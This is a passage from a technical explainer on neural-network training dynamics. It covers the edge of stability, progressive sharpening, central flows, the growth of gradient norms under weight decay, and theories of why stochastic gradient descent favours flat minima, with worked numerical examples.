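If the loss stays bounded while the weights keep moving and $E_K$ grows without limit, this average has to approach $2/\eta$. Litman checked this on a three-layer network at four step sizes, and over 4,000 steps each average approached $2/\eta$ for its step size.

The theorem depends heavily on the condition on $E_K$, which a stable run need not satisfy. Suppose gradient descent starts at $x = 1$ on the parabola with $S = 20$ and uses $\eta = 0.05$, which puts the threshold at 40. The first step lands on the minimum. The squared step lengths add up to 1 and the loss falls by 10, so the formula gives $40 - 20 = 20$, the curvature of the parabola. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that sharpness moves toward 40 in this run. The same is true of any run that stays close to gradient flow, where the loss falls by about $E_K/\eta$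 and the two terms nearly cancel.

The theorem explains why the typical curvature along the steps has to settle around $2/\eta$ during a long-lasting oscillation. If it were lower, every large step would reduce the loss by a definite amount, and the loss can't keep falling forever. But the theorem doesn't explain why the oscillation starts or persists, so progressive sharpening and self-stabilization are still needed for that. Litman also notes that the theorem doesn't predict how long training stays near the threshold or how the loss falls there.

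A simpler result of his lets one detect the edge of stability from the weights alone, without computing a Hessian. If two steps return the weights to within 5% of a step length of where they started, the average curvature along the first step is within 2.5% of $2/\eta$.

### Convergence when the loss doesn't fall steadily

The descent lemma needs a sharpness below $2/\eta$, so proofs that rely on it don't cover training at the edge of stability. Assuming a curvature bound only near the path doesn't help, because the path goes above the threshold. The loss in these runs doesn't fall at every step, so they must violate the conditions of any theorem that concludes it does. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of neural networks by Allen-Zhu and colleagues as an example. Such proofs still apply at the very small step sizes that keep training stable.

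Cohen argues that gradient descent converges because its own oscillation keeps the curvature small, and that the traditional account reverses cause and effect by taking small curvature as given. A convergence proof for this regime therefore has to prove the bound on sharpness rather than assume the loss satisfies it.

The central flow offers a substitute for the steadily falling loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss along the flow never rises, because removing the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness still leaves a direction that doesn't point uphill. The average loss of the real run is approximately

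$$L(w(t)) + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma(t),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance of the oscillation. The first term measures progress along the valley floor and the second is the cost of bouncing between the walls. A rise in the training loss can thus come entirely from the second term while the first is still falling. In the earlier example with $\eta = 0.01$, an oscillation of size 0.01 adds $0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$ to the loss.

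This would give a convergence guarantee only if someone proved that gradient descent stays close to the central flow for long enough. Damian and colleagues prove that it stays close to a similar path, but only for a limited number of steps and with one eigenvalue at the threshold. They say this isn't enough to establish convergence.

Complete proofs exist for some much simpler models. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* proves that gradient descent converges as long as the weights stay in a certain cone-shaped region, even with step sizes above the usual stability limit. The loss after $t$ steps approaches $5/(\eta t)$, so doubling the step size eventually halves the loss at a given step. The proof shows that the weights can't leave the region, and it doesn't require the loss to fall at every step. It depends on the geometry of three data points and two ReLU units,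 though the paper extends parts of the argument to local convergence in more general networks.

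## Do gradient norms grow steadily as well?

Output gradients usually grow throughout training in the networks researchers have examined, but the loss gradient has no general tendency to grow. It can shrink while the sharpness rises, jump when the weights start to oscillate, or climb late in a long run because weight decay has shrunk the weights. Only the claim about output gradients comes from the 2021 work on the edge of stability.

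### What Cohen and colleagues reported

Cohen and colleagues (2021) mainly study sharpness, and the text and captions of their paper describe no curve of the loss-gradient norm. Their closest finding to growing gradients is in an appendix on cross-entropy, where they report that the matrix $g_i g_i^\top$, built from the output gradient of each example, "tends to grow in scale continually during training". They attribute progressive sharpening to this growth.

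Their evidence is the top eigenvalue of the average of these matrices, which kept rising even while the sharpness fell late in training. But this eigenvalue can rise without the gradients getting longer, if they become more aligned. For two examples whose output gradients each have length 1, it is 0.5 when the gradients are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. It can never exceed the average squared length of the gradients, though, so a large enough rise does require longer gradients. Lowell and Kastner's work on layer alignment also suggests that the gradients get longer.

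In 2018, Santurkar and colleagues argued that batch normalisation improves "effective smoothness", the largest change in the loss gradient along the next step divided by the distance moved. In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues also tracked this ratio in a convolutional network with and without batch normalisation. In both cases it stayed near zero at first, then jumped to $2/\eta$ when training reached the edge of stability. A full step has length $\eta\|\nabla L\|$, so at that rate the gradient changes by $2\|\nabla L\|$ over the step, exactly enough to reverse it. The ratio measures how quickly the gradient changes direction or length as the weights move, and it doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

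In the 2025 version of their paper on central flows, Cohen, Damian and colleagues plot the squared norm of the loss gradient over whole training runs and compare it with a prediction. They explain how large the norm is under gradient descent and where it comes from, but they don't claim that it grows steadily.

### Why the loss gradient can shrink while output gradients grow

For a single example, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by $\ell'$, which for squared loss is the prediction error. Suppose the length of the output gradient grows from 2 to 4 during training while the error falls from 1 to 0.1. The loss-gradient norm then drops from 2 to 0.4, but the Gauss-Newton part of the curvature, which is the squared length of the output gradient, rises from 4 to 16.

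Under cross-entropy, all three quantities can behave differently. In the earlier two-class example, the final layer's weights grow by a factor of 2.5 and the margin goes from 2 to 5. The table shows how the gradients with respect to the earlier layers change, with the initial length of the output gradient set to 1.

| Quantity | Margin 2 | Margin 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-gradient norm | 1 | 2.5 | up 2.5 times |
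| Size of the error, $1-p$ | 0.119 | 0.0067 | down 18 times |
| Loss-gradient norm | 0.119 | 0.017 | down 7 times |
| Contribution to the curvature | 0.105 | 0.042 | down 2.5 times |

The loss gradient falls faster than the curvature because it contains one factor of the output gradient, while the curvature contains two. The factors that shrink, $1-p$ in the gradient and $p(1-p)$ in the curvature, are nearly equal once the network is confident.

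The gradient of the training loss is the average of the gradients of individual examples, which can cancel, as they do for Rosenfeld and Risteski's opposing signals. The individual gradients can therefore grow a lot even if the gradient of the training loss doesn't grow.

### When the loss gradient grows along gradient flow

Write $g = \nabla L(w)$. Along gradient flow the weights move at the rate $-g$, and the Hessian gives the resulting change in the gradient, so $dg/dt = -Hg$. Taking the inner product with $g$ gives

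$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|^2 = -g^\top H g.$$

The right-hand side is positive only when the loss has negative curvature along the gradient, so the loss-gradient norm grows while that curvature is negative and shrinks while it is positive. The sharpness doesn't appear in this formula, but if it is large and the gradient has a substantial component along the top eigenvector, the norm will usually fall quickly.

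In the two-weight network with $a=b=s$, the curvature along the gradient is $3s^2-1$, which becomes positive at about $s = 0.58$, where the loss-gradient norm peaks. The norm grows at first because the weights start near zero, where the loss surface is almost flat, and move toward a steeper slope.

Changes in the gradient norm are also visible in the loss curve. Along gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate $\|g\|^2$, so the norm is growing wherever the plot of loss against time gets steeper. If the loss drops fast and then levels off, any growth in the norm happened early, and the norm then shrank.

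This relation also limits how long the norm can keep growing. The integral of $\|g\|^2$ over time is the total drop in the loss, which is at most the initial loss if the loss can't go below zero. For example, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3. If a run starts at that loss and lasts 15 units of time, the squared norm can't average more than $2.3/15 \approx 0.15$. Sharpness has no such limit, and on the VGG with batch normalisation it rose about 350-fold in 15 units of time.

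Finite steps add a second way for the gradient norm to grow. If the curvature along an eigenvector exceeds $2/\eta$, the gradient's component along that eigenvector changes sign and gets larger at every step. This mechanism doesn't exist in gradient flow, and it is the one that matters at the edge of stability.

### How oscillation enlarges the gradient

At the edge of stability, the weights bounce across a valley whose curvature is about $2/\eta$. At a displacement $x$ from the middle of the valley, this produces a gradient of $2x/\eta$ across it, in addition to the gradient that points along the valley. The part across the valley changes sign from step to step, so it averages to zero, but its square does not. Cohen, Damian and colleagues obtain

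$$\text{average of } \|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2 \;\approx\; \|\nabla L(w(t))\|^2 + \frac{4}{\eta^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma(t),$$

where $w_t$ are the weights of the real run, $w(t)$ is the central flow and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance of the oscillation.

The factor $4/\eta^2$ is large at ordinary step sizes. With $\eta = 0.02$ it equals 10,000, so an oscillation with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$ to the average squared gradient norm but only $0.0001/0.02 = 0.005$ to the average loss. In general, an oscillation adds $4/\eta$ times as much to the squared norm as to the loss. An oscillation too small to notice in a loss curve can therefore account for most of the squared gradient norm.

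The formula is approximate because it squares a first-order expansion of the gradient in the displacement. In the self-stabilization example from the previous section, with $\eta = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10{,}000$, the oscillation adds 4 to the average squared norm. The next term in the expansion would change this by only 0.00005.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the prediction on a small vision Transformer trained at $\eta = 0.01$. They smoothed the measured squared gradient norm over time and found it closely matched the formula. The squared norm on the central flow was much smaller, so most of the measured norm came from the oscillation. Since the oscillation barely moves the weights along the valley, a large gradient at the edge of stability is a poor sign of fast learning.

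Lowell (2022) found experimentally in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* that, as the dataset grew, a point formed in weight space where the magnitude of the loss gradient became unbounded. Gradient descent quickly brought the network close to this point, and training continued near it. From then on, a few steep directions made up most of the gradient but contributed little to learning. This would mean that the gradient norm can become very large near such a point. It need not keep rising throughout training, since a run that stays at a similar distance from the point may have a roughly constant norm.

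#### Jumps and spikes at the edge

The oscillation formula doesn't imply steady growth either. The variance rises and falls with the strength of the tendency to sharpen. In the central flow, it can also change abruptly when another eigenvalue reaches $2/\eta$ or drops below it. For the vision Transformer run, Cohen, Damian and colleagues plotted the squared gradient along each of the top three eigenvectors. The plot shows oscillation along one eigenvector at first, and along two once the second eigenvalue had reached $2/\eta$.

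On a heavily smoothed plot, several such additions in a row could look like a gradual climb, but the unsmoothed norm can be very uneven. In a convolutional network trained with cross-entropy at $\eta = 0.01$, both the loss and the gradient norm spiked sharply every few hundred steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues say such spikes are relatively common in full-batch training with cross-entropy, especially near the end of training, and that they don't know what causes them.

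### Why norms rise in large training runs

People who train large models usually log the gradient norm, because a sudden change can be an early sign of trouble. Some of these logs show steady growth. Bloomberg's 2023 paper on BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, reported that the gradient norm rose steadily after about 12,000 steps. Such a rise alone doesn't show that the model was moving to a steeper part of the training loss, because the logged number is usually the norm of a minibatch gradient.

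If the examples in a minibatch of size $B$ are independent random draws, the average squared norm of the minibatch gradient is

$$\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the gradients of individual examples. Suppose $\|\nabla L\|^2 = 0.01$, $V = 256$ and $B = 256$. The logged squared norm is then about 1.01, and nearly all of it is sampling noise. If the individual gradients spread out enough to raise $V$ by a fifth, the logged norm goes up by about 10%, even if the full-batch gradient has meanwhile shrunk to half its length.

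This helps explain why people's experience differs between small and large problems. Defazio (2025) notes in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* that minibatch gradients tend to shrink on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, often to nearly zero by the end. A network can fit those datasets almost perfectly, which makes every example's gradient small. Language models typically see each piece of text once or a few times, and the next word is often unpredictable even for a perfect model. Individual examples' gradients therefore never vanish, and the logged norm depends mainly on noise and on the scale of the weights in layers that feed into normalisation.

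#### Smaller weights have larger gradients

For weights whose scale a normalisation layer cancels, differentiating $L(cw) = L(w)$ once gives

$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w).$$

Halving these weights therefore doubles their gradient and quadruples their curvature. Here the gradient norm and sharpness do grow together, but only because the weights are smaller.

Weight decay can cause this kind of shrinkage. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), a study of how normalisation and weight decay together produce loss spikes, tracked the weights of a small network with two scale-invariant layers and an output layer that was not scale-invariant. At a learning rate of 0.03 and with weight decay between 0.01 and 0.1, the weights of the scale-invariant layers shrank much more than those of the output layer.

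#### Defazio's explanation of the late rise

Defazio applied this relationship between weights and gradients to a pattern in long language-model runs. In a model with 120 million parameters, the gradient norm more than doubled toward the end of training. The run used 200 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in batches of 256,000, or about 780,000 steps. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect.

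The derivation starts from SGD with weight decay $\lambda$, in which each step is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is now the minibatch gradient. Since changing the scale of $w$ doesn't change the loss, the gradient has no component along $w$, so it is perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras,

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Gradient steps always lengthen the weights, and weight decay always shortens them. The two effects balance when $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2 \approx \eta^2\|g\|^2$, if one ignores a tiny term in $\lambda^2$. This gives

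$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|w\|} \to \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}.$$

Defazio credits this steady state to earlier work by Van Laarhoven. To test it, he trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$. The formula predicts a ratio of about 0.045. The normalised layers started with different ratios, but all soon approached the predicted value and stayed there.

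Most training runs lower the step size toward zero at the end, which raises the target ratio because $\eta$ is in its denominator. The gradient norm changes less than the ratio, because part of the adjustment comes from smaller weights. If the gradient norm measured with the weights rescaled to length 1 stays constant, then the steady-state gradient norm is proportional to $(\lambda/\eta)^{1/4}$ and the weight norm to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$. Cutting the step size to a sixteenth would then double the gradient norm and halve the weight norm, quadrupling the ratio.

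The ratio rises rapidly at the end of training but stays below its steady-state value, because a small step size also slows the approach to that value. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, each step of weight decay removes one part in 100,000 of the weights, and halving them this way alone would take about 69,000 steps. At a tenth of that step size, it would take ten times as long.

#### Testing the explanation

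Defazio tested the explanation by lowering the weight decay in proportion to the step size, so that $\eta$ cancels out of the formula and the target ratio stays constant. He applied this correction to the normalised layers and tuned the learning rate separately for the ordinary and corrected methods. In the language model, the correction removed most of the rise in the second half of training, kept the weight norms much more stable, and gave lower losses.

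This is strong evidence that weight decay caused most of the rise in that model, although the theory doesn't fit it exactly. The model was trained with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step, and the derivation needs further approximations to cover it. Many Transformer layers also don't feed directly into a normalisation layer, but the correction still worked when Defazio treated every linear layer except the output layer as normalised.

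On ResNet-50, the same correction eliminated the rapid rise at the end, but the gradient norm still drifted slowly upward over the whole run. This drift is the part of Defazio's results that most resembles steady growth, but the theory doesn't cover it and he leaves it unexplained. Output gradients could cause the drift if they grew faster than the errors shrank, but he did not measure the two separately.

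A more recent language-model run suggests that the balance between gradients and weight decay can take a long time to develop and doesn't appear in every layer. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the weights that produce queries and keys, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others, stopped growing after roughly 120 to 180 billion tokens, and from then on weight decay set the rate at which they changed. But the weights that produce the values, the information that attention passes on, kept growing at a slowing rate. A single steady-state formula is therefore unlikely to describe the gradient norm of the whole model.

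### How the norm responds to a smaller step size

The oscillation and weight-decay explanations predict opposite changes in the gradient norm when the step size falls. Suppose a full-batch run is oscillating at a sharpness of 200 with $\eta = 2/200$, and we cut the step size to $2/300$, as Cohen and colleagues did. The factor $1-\eta S$ for the oscillating direction becomes $-1/3$. The oscillation then shrinks threefold at every step, so its contribution to the squared gradient norm shrinks ninefold and is almost gone after five steps. The oscillation can return only once the sharpness reaches the new threshold of 300.

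In a normalised layer with fixed weight decay, a smaller step size instead raises the gradient norm gradually, over thousands of steps. A slow rise that begins as the schedule lowers the step size therefore fits weight decay better than oscillation. One could check this by reducing the weight decay in proportion to the step size and seeing whether the rise disappears. Logging each layer's weight norm would also help, because the weight-decay explanation requires the weights to shrink as their gradients grow.

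## Why was stochastic training expected to favour flat minima?

Researchers expected SGD to favour flat minima because, in experiments from 2016 onward, training with smaller minibatches reached flatter solutions, and they proposed several theories to explain why. Most of these theories are compatible with progressive sharpening because they either limit how sharp a solution can be or describe a push toward flatness that stronger effects can outweigh. The few that predict falling sharpness mostly apply after the network has settled near a minimum.

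### Large and small minibatches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with minibatches of 256 examples and again with minibatches of 10% of the training data. They used Adam, on which AdamW is based, and repeated each experiment from five random starts. They trained until the loss stopped improving.

They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. The score is the rise in loss from the centre of the box to that highest point, divided by one plus the loss at the centre and multiplied by 100. If the loss at the centre is near zero, a score of 200 means that the loss can rise by about 2 within the box.

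| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness score, small batch | Sharpness score, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
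| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues suggested that noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp valleys until they reach one flat enough to stay in despite the noise. To explore this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 passes through the data, saved the weights after each pass, and continued training from each save with large batches. From the early saves, large-batch training still ended at sharp solutions. From later saves, it ended at flatter solutions with better test accuracy, as if the small-batch run had already found a flat valley.

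The table compares sharpness only at the end of each run, so it doesn't show whether sharpness rose or fell during training. But for two of the networks, Keskar and colleagues also plotted sharpness against the loss. The large-batch and small-batch runs had similar sharpness at first. As the loss fell, sharpness rose rapidly in the large-batch runs, while in the small-batch runs it stayed roughly level and then dropped. The large-batch curves look a lot like progressive sharpening, which Cohen and colleagues described in full-batch training five years later.

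Other studies questioned whether batch size itself caused the difference in accuracy. Grosse (2022), in *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, a university lecture, cites experiments by Shallue and colleagues in which larger minibatches never worsened the validation loss across a wide range of tasks. They identified two common confounds. Batch normalisation regularises a network more strongly when minibatches are small, and studies that fix the number of passes through the data give large-batch runs fewer steps. The first confound applies to the networks in the table, which used batch normalisation, but the second is less of a concern because training continued until the loss stopped improving. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports a study that eliminated the accuracy gap by adjusting the number of updates.

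### Solutions where SGD cannot settle

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, study networks large enough to fit every training example exactly. At an exact fit, each example's gradient is zero, so SGD stays there unless disturbed. They ask whether a small displacement from this point would shrink or grow as SGD continues.

Their toy problem has one weight, two examples and two solutions. At one solution, the losses of the two examples have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8, and at the other both have curvature 2. The average curvature is 2 at both solutions, so full-batch gradient descent with $\eta = 0.7$ is stable at either. SGD with one example per step multiplies the displacement by 0.86 or $-1.66$ at the uneven solution, depending on the example it draws, so the mean squared displacement grows by a factor of 1.75 per step. At the even solution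 both examples give a factor of $-0.4$, so SGD converges there.

In general, let $a$ be the sharpness and $s$ the "non-uniformity", which in one dimension is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. For minibatches of size $B$, much smaller than the dataset, stability requires approximately

$$a \le \frac{2}{\eta}, \qquad s \le \frac{\sqrt{B}}{\eta}.$$

A larger step size tightens both limits, while a smaller minibatch tightens only the limit on $s$.

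Wu and colleagues tested this on networks trained with squared loss, mostly on 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 with $\eta = 0.01$, non-uniformity was about 350 for full-batch solutions and about 100 for solutions from minibatches of four, for which the predicted maximum was 200. Solutions from smaller minibatches also had lower sharpness. The stability conditions don't directly explain the lower sharpness, but sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional across the trained networks, so limiting one tended to limit the other.

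They also switched from full-batch gradient descent to SGD near the end of training. On FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, gradient descent at $\eta = 0.1$ had reached a solution with a non-uniformity of 45.2. This is above the limit of 20 for SGD with minibatches of four, and after the switch the weights moved to a flatter region within a few iterations. On a version of the data with some random labels, the non-uniformity was 51.7, and SGD with minibatches of 100, which has a limit of 100, stayed at the solution.

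This argument sets an upper limit on sharpness and non-uniformity, but gives no reason to expect one solution below that limit over another. It therefore doesn't explain why the full-batch runs of Wu and colleagues ended close to the limit, even though runs with larger step sizes found flatter solutions. Wu and colleagues guessed that sharp minima might be more common, but progressive sharpening would also produce this result.

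#### Later versions of the stability limit

*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a stricter limit, under which the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, not just the largest, can be at most $2/\eta$ at a linearly stable solution. With squared loss and one example per step, the sum comes from the curvatures of individual examples. At an exact fit, example $i$ has curvature $\|g_i\|^2$ along its output gradient $g_i$, and the average of these curvatures is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

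The effect weakens quickly as minibatches grow. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that SGD has the same stability threshold as an algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability roughly $1/B$ and a full-batch step otherwise. With $B = 256$, nearly all of those steps would be full-batch, so the threshold is usually close to that of gradient descent. Stability alone therefore cannot easily explain the large differences that Keskar and colleagues found between minibatches of 256 and several thousand. Their experiments also used Adam and cross-entropy, which the theory does not cover.

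These limits require the mean squared displacement to stay bounded, and a few extreme runs can dominate that average. Suppose SGD multiplies the displacement by 0.1 or $-1.6$ with equal probability. The mean square grows by 29% per step, but one step of each kind leaves the displacement at 16% of its original size, so a typical run converges. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore uses a condition based on the typical growth rate of a displacement instead. SGD can sometimes settle at solutions that the mean-square condition rules out.

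### Escaping from a sharp valley

Noise can also carry the weights out of a stable valley. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculate how long this takes, using a method physicists developed for particles crossing an energy barrier. They assume that the minibatch noise is small and roughly Gaussian, that the loss is approximately quadratic near the minimum and at the top of the barrier, and that the weights have had time to spread out to near equilibrium within the valley.

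The noise is stronger in sharp directions. Near a minimum, its covariance is approximately $H/B$. Xie and colleagues checked this on a small network trained on handwritten digits and found a correlation of up to 0.999. A sharp valley therefore shakes the weights more. Its average escape time, measured as steps multiplied by $\eta$, is

$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{|\lambda_b|}\exp\!\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{\lambda_a} + \frac{1-s}{|\lambda_b|}\right)\right].$$

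Here $\lambda_a$ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, $\lambda_b$ is the negative curvature at the top of the barrier, and $\Delta L$ is the barrier's height. The number $s$ now lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the route.

Suppose $B = 32$, $\eta = 0.01$, $\Delta L = 0.05$ and $s = 0.5$, and compare two valleys with curvatures of 20 and 10 that are otherwise alike. Escaping from the flatter valley takes about 3,000 times as long as escaping from the sharper one. Doubling the batch size to $B = 64$ raises this ratio to nearly 9 million, but it also makes both escapes far slower, so a large-batch run may never leave the first valley it enters.

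Xie and colleagues tested the formula by simulating 100 escapes at each setting, on a ten-dimensional test function and on small networks, some with layers only ten units wide. The escape rate depended on curvature, batch size and step size as predicted.

Wu and colleagues had argued in 2018 that such escapes are too slow to explain their runs, which left their minima within a few iterations. Instability explains those runs better. The simulated escapes took between 50 and 100,000 iterations, so both mechanisms could operate, but on different timescales.

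The formula describes jumps between separate valleys. If it applies, training moves the weights toward flatter valleys over time. But Grosse cautions that the solutions of a large network may form a continuous surface with no barriers between them. Xie and colleagues also leave out third-order terms of the loss. Progressive sharpening depends on those terms, so their theory can't predict whether sharpness rises or falls as the weights move along a valley.

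### Drift toward low gradient noise

Another diffusion argument needs no barriers. If gradient noise is stronger in some regions than in others, random motion carries the weights out of noisy regions quickly and out of quiet ones slowly, so they tend to collect where the noise is low. Let $C(w)$ be the covariance matrix of the individual examples' gradients. If we treat SGD as a diffusion, the equation for the probability density of the weights contains an extra drift term,

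$$-\frac{\eta}{2B}\,\nabla\cdot C(w),$$

where entry $i$ of $\nabla\cdot C$ is the sum over $j$ of $\partial C_{ij}/\partial w_j$. With a single weight, this is just $-\frac{\eta}{2B}$ times the slope of the noise variance.

Uneven diffusion need not cause uneven concentration. Air molecules diffuse slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, but at a uniform temperature the air there is no denser than in the rest of the room, because molecules enter the pile no faster than they leave it. But a random walk whose speed depends on its current position does spend more time where it moves slowly. If it leaves position A once per second on average and position B four times per second, and is equally likely to step either way, it has to spend four times as long at A for the flows between them to balance.

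SGD resembles the random walk because it computes each minibatch gradient at the current weights, so the noise in a step depends on where the step starts. "Drift" here refers to where training runs spend their time. It does not refer to the average step, which is still $-\eta\nabla L$ from any given weights because the noise averages to zero at every point.

A region with low noise is also not necessarily flat. If $C$ equalled the Hessian $H$, the formula would become $-\frac{\eta}{2B}\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$, which would push training toward a smaller sum of curvatures. Measurements by Xie and colleagues support a close link between the two matrices near minima, but the link may not hold elsewhere. If a network can fit every example exactly, the noise is zero at every such solution, whether sharp or flat.

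### Random motion in a narrowing valley

Noise can push training toward flatter regions even if its strength is the same everywhere. Grosse illustrates this with a funnel-shaped loss. Gradient descent moved straight downhill, but when he added random noise to the gradients, the average of 100 runs drifted toward the flatter part of the funnel, and more noise caused more drift.

The mechanism is the same as in self-stabilization, except that minibatch noise rather than oscillation keeps the weights on the valley walls. Noise can do this at any sharpness, so the push toward flatter regions can begin before the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$.

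#### Label noise

The push is easiest to calculate when training adds a fresh random error to the correct answer at every step. Suppose the network fits the true answers exactly under squared loss, and the added errors have variance $\sigma^2$. The minibatch gradient then has covariance $\sigma^2H/B$. Sharp directions receive more noise but also pull the weights back more strongly, and for small steps these effects cancel. The weights end up with the same variance, $\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$, in every direction that has positive curvature. Putting this into the averaged gradient from the central flow gives an extra push of

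$$-\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

So the weights slowly drift along the set of solutions toward a smaller sum of curvatures.

The network with output $ab$ and target 1 shows how slow this can be. The update rule multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2e^2$ at each step, where $e$ is the error on that step, including label noise. Without label noise, the errors vanish as the network fits the target, and $a^2-b^2$ stops changing. With label noise, $a^2-b^2$ keeps shrinking toward zero, where $a=b$ and the solution is as flat as possible. Starting from $a=2$ and $b=0.5$, with $\eta = 0.01$ and label noise of standard deviation 0.5, $a^2-b^2$ takes about 27,000 steps to halve, compared with 16 steps for an ordinary error in the output. Halving $a^2-b^2$ lowers the sharpness from 4.25 to 2.74.

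Blanc and colleagues (2020), Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), and Li, Wang and Arora (2022) developed theories of this slow drift. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that existing analyses of this kind hold only in limits such as very small step sizes, and only once the loss is near zero. Before then, the loss gradient usually has a much larger effect than this drift and can move the weights toward sharper regions. Label-noise theory therefore predicts a net fall in curvature only after the period in which progressive sharpening is strongest.

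### Finite steps as a penalty on steepness

Randomness is not essential for a push toward flatness. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that the finite steps of full-batch gradient descent can also produce one. Over a time $\eta$, gradient flow moves the weights by

$$-\eta\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2H\nabla L$$

plus smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. Gradient descent moves them by $-\eta\nabla L$ alone. To match it, we have to add $-\frac{1}{2}\eta H\nabla L$ to the flow's velocity. Since $H\nabla L = \frac{1}{2}\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, the corrected flow goes downhill on a modified loss:

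$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2.$$

Small finite steps therefore act like a penalty on the squared norm of the loss gradient. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this regularisation exists only relative to gradient flow, because a full-batch step is exactly $-\eta\nabla L$.

Barrett and Dherin predicted that larger steps would lead to flatter solutions. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5 and widths from 50 to 1,600 units. When test accuracy peaked, networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients. In networks with 400 units per layer, Barrett and Dherin also perturbed the weights, and the gradients stayed smaller for larger steps. "Flat" here means a shallow slope, and they did not measure the top Hessian eigenvalue.

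The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it can't favour one exact minimum over another once training has reached one. Barrett and Dherin also show that minima of the original loss remain minima of the modified loss, so the penalty doesn't help gradient descent escape them and can only change the path it takes to reach them.

#### The version for minibatches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the calculation to SGD that uses every example once per pass through the data. They average over the order of the minibatches. If there are $m$ minibatches with losses $L_k$, the modified loss is

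$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^m\|\nabla L_k - \nabla L\|^2.$$

The new term penalizes differences between minibatch gradients. Its average over random minibatches much smaller than the dataset is approximately $\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,C$, so smaller minibatches make it stronger. With label noise near an exact fit, $C = \sigma^2H$, and the term becomes the same penalty on the sum of curvatures as before.

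The calculation requires $m\eta$ to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation, but $m\eta$ is about 39 for 50,000 images in minibatches of 128 at $\eta = 0.1$. They do have some experimental support. On CIFAR-10, explicitly adding the penalty removed the test-accuracy advantage of larger steps and smaller minibatches. This result is about accuracy and doesn't show that the penalty lowers sharpness.

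#### The 2025 test

In the 2025 version of their paper on central flows, Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared gradient descent with gradient flow, both with and without the full-batch correction. They trained a convolutional network on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss and $\eta = 0.01$. Below the stability threshold, ordinary gradient flow already approximated gradient descent well, and the corrected flow was visibly closer. After training reached the edge of stability, gradient descent moved far away from both flows. They concluded that most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow comes from oscillation, which the correction doesn't capture.

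A quadratic loss shows why it fails. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ in one step, or in time $\eta$ for the flows.

| $\eta\lambda$ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

At $\eta\lambda = 0.5$ the correction brings the flow closer to gradient descent. At the threshold, gradient descent bounces between the sides of the valley without getting closer to the floor, while the corrected flow goes almost straight there. The corrected flow therefore lacks the oscillation that holds down the sharpness of real networks.

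### A force, a ceiling and a net change

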